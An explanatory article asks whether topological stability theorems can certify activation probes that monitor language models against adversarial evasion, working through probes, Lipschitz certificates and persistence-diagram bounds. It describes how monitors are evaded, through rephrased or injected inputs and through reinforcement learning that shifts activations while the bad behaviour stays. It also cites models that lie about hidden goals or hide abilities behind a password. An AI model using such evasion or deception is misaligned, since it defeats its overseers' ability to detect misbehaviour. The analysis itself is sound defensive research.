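# Can topological stability guarantees make activation monitors robust to adversarial evasion?

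## What is an activation monitor, and what would it mean to certify one?

An activation monitor is a classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally, rather than its input or output text, and raises a flag when those numbers resemble the ones produced by known bad examples. It may look for deception, requests for help with a cyberattack, or instructions hidden in a web page. Large AI companies already run such monitors. Like all classifiers, they make mistakes, and the mistakes that matter most for security are those an attacker causes deliberately by finding a version of a harmful input that the monitor misses.

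*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo et al., 2025) describes the shape of activations in six language models. It uses persistent homology, a technique from topology that records how a set of points is connected and where it has holes. Stability theorems guarantee that when the points move a little, this record changes only a little. Whether that makes a monitor built on such a record provably hard to fool depends on what the theorems bound and on every step between an attacker's text and the monitor's decision.

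### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Mistral 7B, one of the models Fay and colleagues studied, has 32 layers. Each layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token, and this vector is called the token's activation at that layer. A typical vector has 4,096 numbers, so a 500-token prompt yields about two million numbers at each layer.

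The commonest activation monitor is a linear probe. Write h for an activation. The probe consists of a vector of weights w, as long as h, and one further number b, and its score is

w·h + b,

which means: multiply each entry of h by the matching entry of w, add up the products, and add b. If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe raises a flag. Developers find w and b by logistic regression on labelled examples, adjusting them until the harmful examples score high and the harmless ones low. Geometrically, the probe places a flat boundary in the space of activations and flags whatever lies on one side of it.

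A monitor scores many tokens in a prompt but has to reach one decision, so it also needs a rule for combining the scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) compares several. The simplest takes the mean over all tokens, but a short harmful passage in a long prompt barely changes the mean. One design the paper proposes keeps only the highest-scoring token for each of several learned scoring directions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), from Anthropic, averages the scores over a sliding window of tokens during training, so that a single odd token cannot cause the whole exchange to be flagged. More elaborate probes replace the linear formula with a small neural network.

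The most obvious reason to monitor activations instead of text is cost. Kramár and colleagues point out that using a second language model to check everything the first one handles can double the cost of a service if the two are comparably capable. A probe adds almost nothing, because the model has already computed the activations. Their best probe performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, prompted to act as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of cases where the probe was unsure to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

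Companies therefore use probes as a first line of defence. Google DeepMind uses them in public versions of Gemini. The Anthropic system runs a linear probe on all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more compute. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a reviewer model.

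Besides cost, another reason to monitor activations is that the text may not show whether a model is lying. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, one honestly and the other falsely. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure and gave a reader no way to tell which denial was the lie. A probe on the activations still scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest denial 99.5% of the time. With its threshold set in advance on other data, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. The advantage was slim on the more ordinary task of catching an AI agent at sabotage, with 98.7% on the same ranking measure against 97.7% for the best text monitor, although the text monitors saw only the agent's actions and not its reasoning.

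The obvious alternative is to read the model's written reasoning, since many models now produce a chain of thought before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes this approach as promising but imperfect, and warns that it may be fragile. More recent tests partly support that warning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that let an overseer catch a misbehaving agent, in tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on frontier models before release. Many of those properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. That makes a monitor that doesn't rely on written reasoning more valuable, provided it is robust to attempts to evade it.

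### Two kinds of pressure

An input adversary changes the model's input but not its weights, the numbers fixed at the end of training that determine what each layer computes. The adversary may be a user who rephrases a forbidden request until it goes through, or a third party who plants an instruction in a document that the model will later retrieve. Either one searches for text that still does the harm but whose activations fall on the unflagged side of the boundary.

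Current probes offer limited protection against a determined search of this kind. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attacks that adapt to the defence. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues report that in more than 1,700 hours of testing, no tester found a single attack that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. But their result is for a whole system, in which a separate classifier model backs up the probe, and it covers only the attacks the testers tried.

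In model-level adaptation, the weights or the learned behaviour change, so the same text produces different activations from those the monitor was trained on. Somebody may do this deliberately, as Fay and colleagues did when they fine-tuned two models to hide their abilities until a password appeared in the prompt. It could also happen without an attacker. If a company trains a model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward, and a monitor's flag reduces that reward, then training favours any change that makes a flag less likely, including a change in the activations that leaves the bad behaviour in place. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of safety papers from January 2026, notes that the Google and Anthropic systems both address misuse by outsiders but that neither tackles "probe evasion from RL". OpenAI's account of its monitoring devotes a section to monitoring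 agents without creating an incentive to obfuscate or evade.

The two cases call for different guarantees. A guarantee against an input adversary can hold the model fixed and cover every text near a given text. Model-level adaptation changes the model itself, so a guarantee against it can't assume a fixed model.

### What a certificate guarantees

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Testing a monitor shows only how it handles the attacks in the test. A certificate is meant to be a proof that covers every attack up to a given size.

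Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on neural networks that come with such proofs, give the definitions. Take a classifier f, an input x, and some way d of measuring the distance between inputs. The classifier is ε-robust at x if every input within distance ε of x receives the same decision:

d(x, x′) ≤ ε implies f(x′) = f(x), for all x′.

Any ε for which this holds is a radius of x. The classifier is certifiable if a program can take x and return a provably correct radius greater than zero. That number is called the certificate, or certified radius. It applies only to x, and other inputs will usually have different radii.

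Robustness and certifiability are independent properties, and Brau and colleagues carefully distinguish them. Developers can train a network on attacked examples until it is very hard to deceive and still be unable to prove that it is. A linear classifier can be certified with a one-line formula, but if the inputs lie close to the boundary, the certified radii are tiny and the proof covers almost nothing an attacker would do.

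They also warn that a certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If a classifier is confidently wrong about x, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. If a monitor misses a lie in a transcript, for example, a large certified radius around that transcript means that the monitor also misses every nearby variant. The certificates relevant to evasion are those around inputs the monitor already flags, because they show how far an attacker must move an input before the monitor stops flagging it.

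Robust accuracy measures stability and correctness together. For a fixed radius ε, it is the share of inputs on which the classifier is both right and ε-robust. Computing it exactly is usually impractical, because an input may be robust without anyone being able to prove it. The literature therefore reports certified robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which ε is a certificate. Suppose a monitor judges 900 of 1,000 test transcripts correctly, and its certificate reaches ε on 600 of those 900. Its ordinary accuracy is 90% and its certified robust accuracy is 60%, so its true robust accuracy on those transcripts is between 60% and 90%.

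### Margins and Lipschitz constants

Most classifiers compute a score before they decide. The margin is how far that score lies above the threshold or, with several classes, how far the highest score lies above the second highest. A large margin is little evidence of robustness unless one also knows how quickly the score can fall as the input changes.

The Lipschitz constant supplies that knowledge. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if

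distance between g(x) and g(x′) ≤ L × distance between x and x′

for every pair of inputs, so L is the most by which g can stretch a distance. With a single score and a threshold, the certificate is then the margin divided by L. (With several classes and ordinary Euclidean distance the divisor is L√2, because one change of input can push the winner down and its rival up at the same time.)

For a linear probe, for example, moving the activation from h to h′ changes the score by w·(h′ − h), which is at most the length of w times the distance moved. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the length of w. If w has length 2 and the score is 3 above the threshold, no shift smaller than 1.5 can remove the flag. A shift of 1.5 straight towards the boundary brings the score down to the threshold, so the certificate in this case could not be larger.

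In an ordinary neural network, a large margin does not guarantee robustness. Brau and colleagues plot the margins of two image classifiers around one photograph. The standard network's margin starts at 10.2 but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The other network, designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, has a smaller margin but a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same photograph.

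When the output of one function becomes the input of the next, their Lipschitz constants multiply. If one step stretches distances at most twofold and the next at most fivefold, the two together stretch them at most tenfold. A proof can therefore handle one step at a time, but the resulting bound tends to be pessimistic because it assumes that each step stretches most in the same direction as the step before. For a deep network, the product is typically far larger than the real constant, and since the certificate divides by it, the certified radius is far too small.

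Lipschitz bounds are one of several ways to obtain a certificate. Verification encodes the network and the allowed perturbation as a system of constraints and uses a solver to check it, but the computation required quickly becomes prohibitive. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. A topological certificate would belong with the Lipschitz bounds, because a stability theorem bounds how much a function can stretch distances.

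### From points to a persistence diagram

This function takes a point cloud, a finite set of activations treated as points in space, and returns a persistence diagram. The designer chooses which activations go in the cloud. Fay and colleagues take the last token's activation at one layer from each prompt and gather 4,096 prompts into a cloud, so a classifier that works on such clouds labels a batch of prompts. A designer could also build the cloud from all the tokens of a single prompt, and the classifier would then label that prompt.

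The Vietoris-Rips filtration is a growing family of shapes built from a set of points as a distance threshold rises from zero. An edge joins two points once the threshold reaches the distance between them. Three points that are all joined to one another form a filled triangle, four form a solid tetrahedron, and so on in higher dimensions. For example, if four points are the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the sides appear when the threshold reaches 1 and the diagonals when it reaches √2, about 1.414.

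While the threshold is below 1, the shape consists of four separate points, or four connected components. At 1, all four sides appear. Three are enough to join the points into one component, and the fourth closes a loop. The loop has a hole in the middle because no diagonal has appeared yet, so there are no triangles to fill it. When the threshold reaches √2, both diagonals appear, every three corners form a filled triangle, and the hole closes.

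The persistence diagram is the list of these events. Every component or loop contributes a pair of numbers, the threshold of its birth and the threshold of its death, and such a pair is called a bar, with a length equal to death minus birth. For the square:

- components: three bars (0, 1), and one bar (0, ∞) for the component that survives for good;
- loops: one bar (1, √2), of length about 0.414.

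Each bar can be plotted as a point, with birth on the horizontal axis and death on the vertical axis. Every point lies above the diagonal where birth equals death, and short-lived features lie close to it. Some software uses half the distance between data points as its threshold, which halves every birth and death value.

Saying that a diagram moves "a little" requires a distance between diagrams. If we enlarge the square by a tenth about its centre, its sides measure 1.1, the components merge at 1.1, and the loop lasts from 1.1 to about 1.556. To compare the two diagrams, we pair each bar of the old one with a bar of the new one, and call the larger of the changes in birth and death the shift of that pair. The bottleneck distance is the largest shift, under the pairing that makes this largest shift as small as possible. The three finite component bars each shift by 0.1, so the distance for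 components is 0.1. The loop's birth changes by 0.1 and its death by 0.141, so the distance for loops is 0.141. Each corner of the square has moved by only 0.071, half the change in the loop's death.

Two diagrams can have different numbers of bars, so the rules also allow a bar to be paired with the nearest point on the diagonal, at a distance of half the bar's length. If we add a fifth point at the centre of the original square, it joins all four corners at a threshold of about 0.707. When the sides appear at 1, they complete triangles that fill in at once, so no loop forms. The original loop is therefore paired with the diagonal, and the bottleneck distance between the two loop diagrams is half of 0.414, or about 0.207.

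The Wasserstein distance uses the same pairings but adds up the shifts, whereas the bottleneck distance takes the largest. (The general version of order p raises the shifts to the power p, adds them, and takes the p-th root; order 1 is the plain sum.) For the enlarged square, the order-1 Wasserstein distance for components is 0.3, three times the bottleneck distance. The gap is far wider in a realistic cloud of 4,096 points, which has 4,095 finite component bars. If each bar shifts by 0.001, the bottleneck distance is 0.001, while the Wasserstein distance can exceed 4.

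### From a diagram to a decision

A diagram is a list of varying length, but an ordinary classifier needs a fixed number of inputs, so a rule called a vectorisation converts each diagram into a fixed number of values. Fay and colleagues compute 41 numbers from each diagram, including the mean and spread of the births, deaths and lengths, the number of bars, the sum of their lengths, and an entropy that is highest when all the bars are equally long. For the finite component bars of the unit square, the mean death is 1, the number of bars is 3 and the total length is 3. They then discarded numbers that largely duplicated others and fitted a logistic regression to the rest. This regression is also a linear probe, but its input is a summary of shape instead of an activation.

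A topological monitor is therefore a composition of functions:

text → activations → point cloud → persistence diagram → vectorisation → decision

Because Lipschitz constants multiply across steps, every Lipschitz certificate for the monitor has the same form. Suppose that every step from the text to the final score has a known Lipschitz constant, that the product of these constants is L, and that a flagged input scores m above the threshold. Then no change to the text smaller than m/L can remove the flag, whatever unit is used to measure changes to text. A stability theorem provides the constant for only one step, from the point cloud to the diagram. The model determines the first step, from the text to the point cloud, and the monitor's designer chooses the last two, from the diagram to the score. If any of these three steps has an enormous constant, or none at all, the stability theorem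 cannot make up for it.

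## What exactly do the stability theorems promise?

Mathematicians have proved several stability theorems for the step from the point cloud to the persistence diagram, which differ in how they measure a change in the diagram. The Lipschitz constant is 2 if the measure is the largest shift of any bar, regardless of the number of points or dimensions. If the measure is instead the sum of the shifts of all the bars, the known constants for loops grow with the number of points, and for a cloud of 4,096 activations they are in the millions or far higher.

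### The bottleneck theorem

The original theorem is about functions, such as the height f(x) of the ground at each point x in a hilly region. For each threshold t, the ground no higher than t forms an area that grows as t rises. A new patch, or component, appears at the bottom of each valley, and components merge at the passes between valleys. A ring of low ground around a hill leaves a hole that closes when t reaches the summit. The thresholds at which components and holes appear and disappear form the persistence diagram of f, as they do for the growing shapes built from a point cloud.

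Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2005), in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams*, compared the diagrams of two functions f and g on the same space. They proved that

bottleneck distance between the diagrams of f and g ≤ largest value of |f(x) − g(x)|.

Suppose the heights in two surveys of the region differ by at most 2 metres at every spot. Then we can match their bars so that no birth or death shifts by more than 2 metres. Every bar longer than 4 metres has a partner in the other diagram. A bar of 4 metres or less may have none, because it lies within 2 metres of the diagonal.

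The conditions are mild. The space must be one that can be built from finitely many triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts. The functions must be continuous, with finitely many thresholds at which the topology changes and finitely many holes at each threshold. The difference between f and g can be arbitrarily rough. Long bars are stable, but the number of bars can change greatly. If the second survey adds ten thousand one-metre bumps, its diagram gains thousands of short bars, and the bottleneck distance still stays within 2 metres.

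The stability theorem covers a bar's birth and death values, but not the places in the space that produce them, which Cohen-Steiner and colleagues note can change abruptly. In the unit square, the loop appears together with the fourth side, and a tiny movement of the corners can change which side comes fourth. The birth value then hardly changes, but a different pair of corners produces it. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about tracing a long bar back to particular tokens or prompts to explain a flag.

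### Moving the points of a cloud

Applying the theorem to a point cloud requires a function whose growing sets are the shapes of the Vietoris-Rips filtration. *Through the Grapevine* (2025) describes the standard choice. Every subset of the cloud, from single points up, is treated as a simplex, and its value is its diameter, the largest distance between any two of its points. The shape at threshold t then consists of exactly the simplices with a value of at most t.

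Now let every point move by at most ε. The distance between two points changes by at most 2ε, since each end contributes at most ε. A diameter is the largest of several such distances, so it also changes by at most 2ε. The bottleneck theorem then gives

bottleneck distance between the old and new diagrams ≤ 2ε.

If each corner of the unit square moves by at most 0.05, for example, each end of the loop's bar shifts by at most 0.1. The bar originally ran from 1 to 1.414, so it now starts no later than 1.1, ends no earlier than 1.314, and is at least 0.214 long. The loop can't have vanished, because matching its bar to the diagonal would require a shift of 0.207, more than the 0.1 the theorem allows. By the same reasoning, any bar of length ℓ survives as long as every point moves by less than ℓ/4, which is about 0.10 for the square.

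The constant 2 cannot be made smaller, because when the square grew by a tenth in the earlier example, the loop's death shifted exactly twice as far as each corner moved. For a particular deformation, though, the loop can survive larger moves than the theorem guarantees. For example, the square becomes a rhombus if two opposite corners move inward and the other two move outward by the same amount. When each corner moves by 0.05, the loop lasts from 1.0025 to 1.314, so its death has shifted as far as the theorem allows but its birth has barely changed. The loop disappears only once each corner has moved by about 0.19.

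*A Mathematical Framework for Topological Causal Data Analysis* (2026) notes that the constant 2 also depends on how one labels the thresholds. With the half-distance thresholds that some software uses, the constant is 1. Switching doesn't help a designer, because the bars shrink too and the same movement of the points still removes them.

### Clouds of different sizes

If the cloud consists of the prompt's tokens, an attacker who adds a sentence to the prompt adds points to the cloud. The argument above applies only when every old point has one new position, so it doesn't cover this case. The more general theorem uses the Hausdorff distance between two clouds, which is the smallest h such that every point in each cloud is within distance h of some point in the other. When an attacker adds one point, the Hausdorff distance between the old and new clouds is the distance from that point to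 its nearest neighbor in the old cloud. This is almost zero for a near-copy of an existing point and large for a point far from all the others.

*Persistence stability for geometric complexes* (Chazal, de Silva and Oudot, 2012) gives a short proof that the bottleneck distance is at most twice the Hausdorff distance. If the Hausdorff distance is h, every point of each cloud can be paired with at least one point of the other that is no more than h away. Points that form a simplex in the first cloud at threshold t lie within t of one another, so their partners lie within t + 2h of one another and form a simplex by threshold t + 2h. The same holds in the other direction. Each filtration therefore maps into the other with a delay of 2h, and an algebraic theorem then gives a matching of the bars in which no birth or death shifts by more than 2h.

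Chazal and colleagues actually proved something slightly stronger. Their theorem uses the Gromov-Hausdorff distance, which compares only the distances inside each cloud and ignores where the clouds lie, so it is never larger than the Hausdorff distance. (The same indifference to position means that different clouds can share a diagram, a difficulty for monitors that a later section examines.)

Adding a fifth point at the centre of the unit square shows how loose the Hausdorff bound can be. The new point is 0.707 from the nearest corner, so the theorem allows a bottleneck distance of up to 1.414, but the actual distance between the two loop diagrams was 0.207. A single outlier can make the bound uninformative, however little the other points move.

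### Which constructions have the guarantee?

The guarantee holds for the Vietoris-Rips filtration and a few related filtrations, but not for persistence diagrams in general. One of these, the Čech filtration, places a ball of growing radius around each point and fills in a simplex when the balls around its corners share a point. Chazal and colleagues show that the bottleneck distance between two Čech persistence diagrams is at most the Hausdorff distance between the point sets, without the factor of 2.

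A cloud of M points has 2^M − 1 simplices, so a smaller filtration is desirable, but some smaller filtrations are unstable. *Delaunay-Rips filtration* (2025) discusses one that keeps only the simplices of the Delaunay triangulation, which divides the space between points into triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts. Its diagrams can jump when the points lie in special positions, such as four on one circle. The witness complex, another smaller substitute, uses a small set of landmarks as its vertices and the other data points only to decide which landmarks to join. Chazal and colleagues give an example on a line with landmarks at 0 and 1. Adding landmarks at −0.01 and 1.01 changes the landmark set by a Hausdorff distance of only 0.01, yet the two diagrams are at least 0.98 apart.

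Preprocessing the data can also break the guarantee. If a designer first discards points in sparse regions, a tiny movement can determine whether a point is kept, which greatly changes the point cloud used to build the filtration.

The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. The proof by Chazal and colleagues works for any symmetric measure of dissimilarity, even one that violates the triangle inequality, but it bounds the change in the diagram by the change in the dissimilarities. The designer still has to show that a small shift in the activations changes the dissimilarities only slightly. If the measure is the angle between two activations, a shift of 0.05 barely turns a long vector but can reverse one of length 0.03.

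### Adding up the shifts

A classifier that adds up bar lengths responds to the bars' total shift, which the order-1 Wasserstein distance measures. Many proven guarantees for vectorisations are also stated in terms of this distance, so bounding it would help a monitor's designer more than bounding the largest shift.

Skraba and Turner (2020), in *Wasserstein Stability for Persistence Diagrams*, proved such a bound for any finite collection of simplices, and for more general building blocks as well. Let f and g each assign a value to every simplex, with no simplex appearing before its own edges and corners. For order 1, their theorem is

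Wasserstein distance between the diagrams of f and g ≤ sum of |f(σ) − g(σ)| over all simplices σ.

The theorem holds for every order p, with the sum on the right changed in the same way as the distance, and as p grows the result approaches the bottleneck theorem. (Skraba and Turner add the change in a bar's birth to the change in its death, while the definition given earlier counts only the larger of the two. That definition never gives a larger distance, so the bound holds for it as well.)

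The proof moves gradually from f to g. At time t, which runs from 0 to 1, each simplex σ has the value (1 − t)f(σ) + t·g(σ). Each value changes at a constant rate, so two simplices can swap order at most once. Skraba and Turner (2021) use the same method to prove the bottleneck theorem in *Notes on an Elementary Proof for the Stability of Persistence Diagrams*, and count at most n(n − 1)/2 swaps for n simplices. The swaps divide the path from f to g into finitely many pieces.

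Within one piece, the order of the simplices stays the same. The standard algorithm for persistence diagrams uses only this order to pair the simplex that creates a feature with the simplex that destroys it, so the pairs also stay the same. We can therefore match each bar at one end of the piece with the bar at the other end that comes from the same two simplices. The bar's birth changes by exactly as much as the value of the creating simplex, and its death by as much as the value of the destroying simplex. No simplex belongs to two pairs, so the total shift of the bars is at most the total change over all simplices.

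At a swap, two simplices have the same value and either order gives the same diagram, so the diagram doesn't jump from one piece to the next. Since every value changes at a constant rate, the bounds for the pieces add up to the total difference between f and g, which completes the proof.

Applying the theorem directly to point clouds gives large bounds. Only edges and triangles can begin or end a loop, and the unit square has six edges and four triangles. If every corner moves by at most 0.05, the value of each edge and triangle changes by at most 0.1, so the theorem gives a bound of 1 on the total shift. But four points can form at most one loop, and its two ends can shift by at most 0.1 each, or 0.2 altogether. The bound is five times too large because it includes changes in the values of simplices that neither begin nor end a lasting bar.

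### How many bars can one point move?

Skraba and Turner obtain a sharper result for point clouds by counting only the simplices that matter. They define a constant C(d,k), where d is the dimension of the space and k is 0 for components, 1 for loops and so on. It is the largest number of births and deaths in the k-dimensional diagram that can depend on the position of a single point, over all possible clouds. When it is finite,

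order-1 Wasserstein distance between the diagrams ≤ C(d,k) × total distance the points move.

If the clouds differ in size, the total runs over a pairing in which points may appear more than once. (For orders p above 1, the paper puts the p-th root of C(d,k) in this formula. An extra factor of at most 2 is needed there, because both ends of an edge can move.)

For components the constant is finite in every dimension, because only a limited number of the edges that merge components can meet at one point. If two edges leave a point v at an angle of less than 60 degrees, the distance between their far ends is less than the length of the longer edge. By the time the longer edge appears, the shorter edge and the edge between the far ends have already connected its two ends, so it merges nothing. The edges at v that merge components must therefore be at least 60 degrees apart, and at most six can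 fit in a plane.

Far more directions fit in higher dimensions. The packing bound that Skraba and Turner cite grows with the dimension d roughly as 2^(0.401d), which is about 10^494 for activations of 4,096 numbers. In a cloud of 4,096 points, no point has more than 4,095 edges, so counting the points gives a much smaller constant.

For loops in the plane, Skraba and Turner prove that C(2,1) is at most 18. In three or more dimensions, they show that no uniform constant exists for loops, using a construction that resembles a curved ladder. The ends of the rungs lie on a sphere, each rung is slightly shorter than the sphere's radius, and neighbouring rungs are close together. One more point lies at the centre of the sphere. When the rungs appear, every gap between two neighbouring rungs becomes a loop. The diagonals that would close these gaps are slightly longer than the radius, so the centre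 point joins to all the rung ends first and fills every gap at once.

The death of every loop in this ladder depends on the position of the central point, so moving that point can shift all the deaths. Narrower gaps make room for as many rungs as desired. The largest shift still stays within the bottleneck theorem's bound, but the total shift grows with the number of gaps. The same obstruction applies to every kind of hole from loops up to dimension d − 1. Projecting the activations onto a plane would restore the constant of 18, but it would discard almost all the information they contain.

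A bound that depends on the size of the cloud is still possible. Skraba and Turner count every edge and triangle that could contain a given point, and for loops and order 1 they obtain a factor of

(M² − 1) + (M² − 1)(M² − 2)/2 = M²(M² − 1)/2

for clouds of up to M points. With M = 4,096, the size of the clouds that Fay and colleagues used, this is about 1.4 × 10^14. The corresponding factor in the bottleneck bound is 2.

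Most of that number comes from allowing the two clouds to differ in size. The pairing may then repeat points, so the cloud partway between the two can have up to M² points. If each point moves to one new position, the same count with M points gives M(M − 1)/2, or about 8.4 million. If one activation moves by 0.001 and the rest stay fixed, the bottleneck theorem limits the shift of each birth and death to 0.002, but the Wasserstein bound allows the loops a total shift of about 8,400.

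An actual diagram will usually move much less. If neither the old nor the new cloud has more than 1,000 loops, there are at most 2,000 bars to match. Each shifts by at most 0.002, so the order-1 distance under the earlier definition is at most 4. But this calculation requires a limit on the number of loops in the new cloud, which the bottleneck theorem doesn't provide. A small movement can create many short bars, just as the second survey of the hills could add thousands of bumps.

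Skraba and Turner remark that their bad configurations are very specific and do not occur when the points are sufficiently random. This is reassuring for measurement noise but less so for security, because an attacker looks for unusual configurations on purpose. However, attackers who can only edit text may be unable to produce such configurations.

### A theorem that researchers often misapply

An earlier Wasserstein theorem appears to avoid these difficulties. Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and colleagues (2010), in *Lipschitz Functions Have Lp-stable Persistence*, proved that for suitable functions f and g,

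order-p Wasserstein distance ≤ C^(1/p) × (largest value of |f(x) − g(x)|)^(1 − k/p), for p ≥ k.

Here C depends on the space and on the Lipschitz constants of f and g. The number k comes from a condition on the space, which is that the sum of the k-th powers of the bar lengths must stay below one limit for all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. According to the paper, the inequality does not hold for all continuous functions.

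Skraba and Turner call this theorem "one of the most misunderstood and miscited results" in topological data analysis. They describe three common errors: using a small p, often 1 or 2, with high-dimensional data; claiming the theorem shows that diagrams are Lipschitz functions of the data; and applying it to Vietoris-Rips filtrations.

The first error is to ignore the size of k. Skraba and Turner show that on a d-dimensional space k must be at least d. If cone-shaped tents of height and radius r cover the space, about 1/r^d of them fit, and each produces a bar of length r, so the sum of the k-th powers of the bar lengths is roughly r^(k − d). If k is smaller than d, this sum grows without limit as the tents shrink. The order p must be at least k, so on a space of 4,096 dimensions the theorem does not cover orders 1 and 2.

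The exponent explains the second error. If k is 4,096 and p is 8,192, the exponent is 1/2, and the bound grows with the square root of the change in the function. The slope of a square root grows without limit near zero, so the inequality provides no Lipschitz constant to divide a margin by. When p = k, the exponent is zero, and the bound doesn't shrink as the change in the function shrinks.

The 2010 theorem concerns Lipschitz functions on a fixed metric space, such as heights on a map. It doesn't cover Vietoris-Rips filtrations, which assign a diameter to each subset of a point cloud, so a designer can't cite it as proof of a Lipschitz guarantee for a cloud of activations. Skraba and Turner say that their own results can now justify many of the applications that mistakenly relied on the theorem. For loops in a cloud of activations, however, the replacement is the bound that grows with the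 number of points.

### Adversaries, models and classifiers

None of these theorems refers to an adversary, but the bottleneck theorem covers adversarial changes because it holds for every movement of the points within ε, including the most damaging one. It takes ε as given and doesn't limit how far changing a word can move an activation.

The stability theorem assumes nothing about language models and would apply equally well to the positions of trees in a forest. If a company retrains its model, the activations before and after form two point clouds, and the theorem limits the difference between their persistence diagrams only if someone can show that the clouds are close.

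All the bounds limit how much a diagram can change when the points move a little, but none sets a minimum change for points that move a lot. A program that returned an empty diagram for every point cloud would be stable, with a Lipschitz constant of zero, but useless as a monitor. Experiments are needed to show whether harmful and harmless inputs have different diagrams.

Finally, a bar can survive while the monitor's decision changes. A monitor that flags any point cloud containing a loop with a bar longer than 0.35 will flag the four corners of a unit square, whose loop has a bar of length 0.414. If each corner moves by 0.05 so that the square becomes a rhombus, the loop survives, as the theorem guarantees, but its bar shrinks to about 0.312 and the monitor no longer flags the cloud.

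## How does a stable diagram become a certified decision?

A monitor that flags any loop longer than 0.35 can have a certificate, provided we work out how fast its score can fall. When a diagram changes by a bottleneck distance of δ, a bar's birth rises by at most δ and its death falls by at most δ, so the length of the longest bar falls by at most 2δ. In the unit square that length is 0.414, which is 0.064 above the threshold. No change of less than 0.032 in the diagram can therefore remove the flag. The diagram changes by at most twice as much as the corners move, so the flag also survives any movement of less than 0.016 per corner. (Pushing the square into a rhombus removes the flag only at about 0.032, so the certificate is cautious.)

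The calculation works because the length of the longest bar has a known Lipschitz constant of 2 with respect to the bottleneck distance. For loops in a cloud of activations, a Lipschitz constant is useful only if it is defined with respect to this distance, because the known bounds on the order-1 Wasserstein distance grow too quickly with the number of points.

### Which vectorisations keep the guarantee?

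The table shows whether some common vectorisations have a Lipschitz constant with respect to each distance. A yes in the first column implies a yes in the second, because the largest shift never exceeds the sum of the shifts.

| Vectorisation | Bottleneck distance | Order-1 Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence image | Only with a cap on the number of bars | Yes |
| Landscape, compared by largest gap | Yes | Yes |
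| Landscape, compared by area | Only with caps on deaths and number of bars | Only with a cap on deaths |
| Stable rank, bottleneck version | Yes | Yes |
| Persistent entropy | No | No |
| Number of loops | No | No |

A persistence image turns the diagram into a picture by placing a smooth blob at each bar's point in the birth-death plane, usually fainter near the diagonal, then adding up the blobs and recording the brightness of each pixel. Skraba and Turner prove that a vectorisation which adds up one contribution per bar can be Lipschitz only with respect to the order-1 Wasserstein distance. The bottleneck distance, for example, fails because a diagram with k copies of the same bar is half the bar's length away from an empty diagram, however large k is, but its picture is k times as bright as the picture of a single copy. The same argument applies to Betti curves, which record how many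 bars are present at each threshold.

A persistence landscape has a tent over each bar, which runs from the bar's birth to its death and peaks at half the bar's length. The k-th landscape is the height of the k-th highest tent at each threshold. If both ends of a bar shift by at most δ, the height of its tent changes by at most δ everywhere. A bar that pairs with the diagonal has a tent no taller than δ. The k-th landscape therefore also changes by at most δ at every threshold, which gives a Lipschitz constant of 1 when the designer compares landscapes by their largest gap.

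This guarantee doesn't hold when landscapes are compared by the area between them. Skraba and Turner take a bar that runs from 0 to a and shorten it by a small amount r. The landscape drops by r over a stretch nearly a/2 long, so the change in area grows with a while the shift in the diagram stays at r. Capping the death values removes the counterexample, but the constant in the resulting bound grows with the cap.

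The certified radius also depends on which distance the classifier's Lipschitz constant refers to. Suppose a designer samples the first landscape at 100 thresholds and passes the 100 heights to a classifier whose constant refers to Euclidean distance. If every height changes by δ, the Euclidean change is 10δ, so the certified radius is a tenth of what the designer would calculate from the landscape's Lipschitz constant of 1 alone.

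Persistent entropy is the entropy of the bar lengths after dividing each by their total. A diagram with one bar of length 1 has entropy 0. Adding a bar of length 0.001 changes the diagram by a bottleneck distance of 0.0005 but raises the entropy by about 0.008, which is 16 times as much. If the added bar has length 0.000001, the ratio is about 30, and it grows without bound as the bar shrinks, so persistent entropy has no Lipschitz constant. Adding a thousand bars of length 0.001 instead of one changes the diagram by the same bottleneck distance but raises the entropy to about 4.1.

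A certificate can use any explicit limit on the change in the score, even one that doesn't come from a Lipschitz constant. *On the stability of persistent entropy and new summary functions for TDA* (2018) gives such a limit for small perturbations, of the form x(log n − log x), where x is proportional to the largest change in the filtration values and n depends on the number of bars. The limit shrinks to zero as x does, so in principle a large enough margin yields a radius. However, the designer needs to know how many bars the diagram could have after the attack, and the bottleneck theorem doesn't limit that number. *Persistent Entropy of Floer Persistence Barcodes* (2026) also describes the continuity of entropy in the bottleneck distance as depending on assumptions about the number of bars and their total length.

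*On the Spectral Synthesis of Lipschitz Vectorizations of Persistence Diagrams* (Fanning and Aktas, 2026) classifies many vectorisations by whether they are Lipschitz in the order-1 Wasserstein distance. Persistent entropy is not Lipschitz, and neither is a standard list of 38 summary statistics that includes it. Fay and colleagues computed 41 numbers from each diagram, including entropy and the number of bars. If a logistic regression gives either of these a non-zero weight, the stability theorem alone cannot certify its decisions.

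### Averages and counts

Some simple statistics keep the stability guarantee, such as the mean death time of the components in a Vietoris-Rips filtration, as long as the number of points stays the same.

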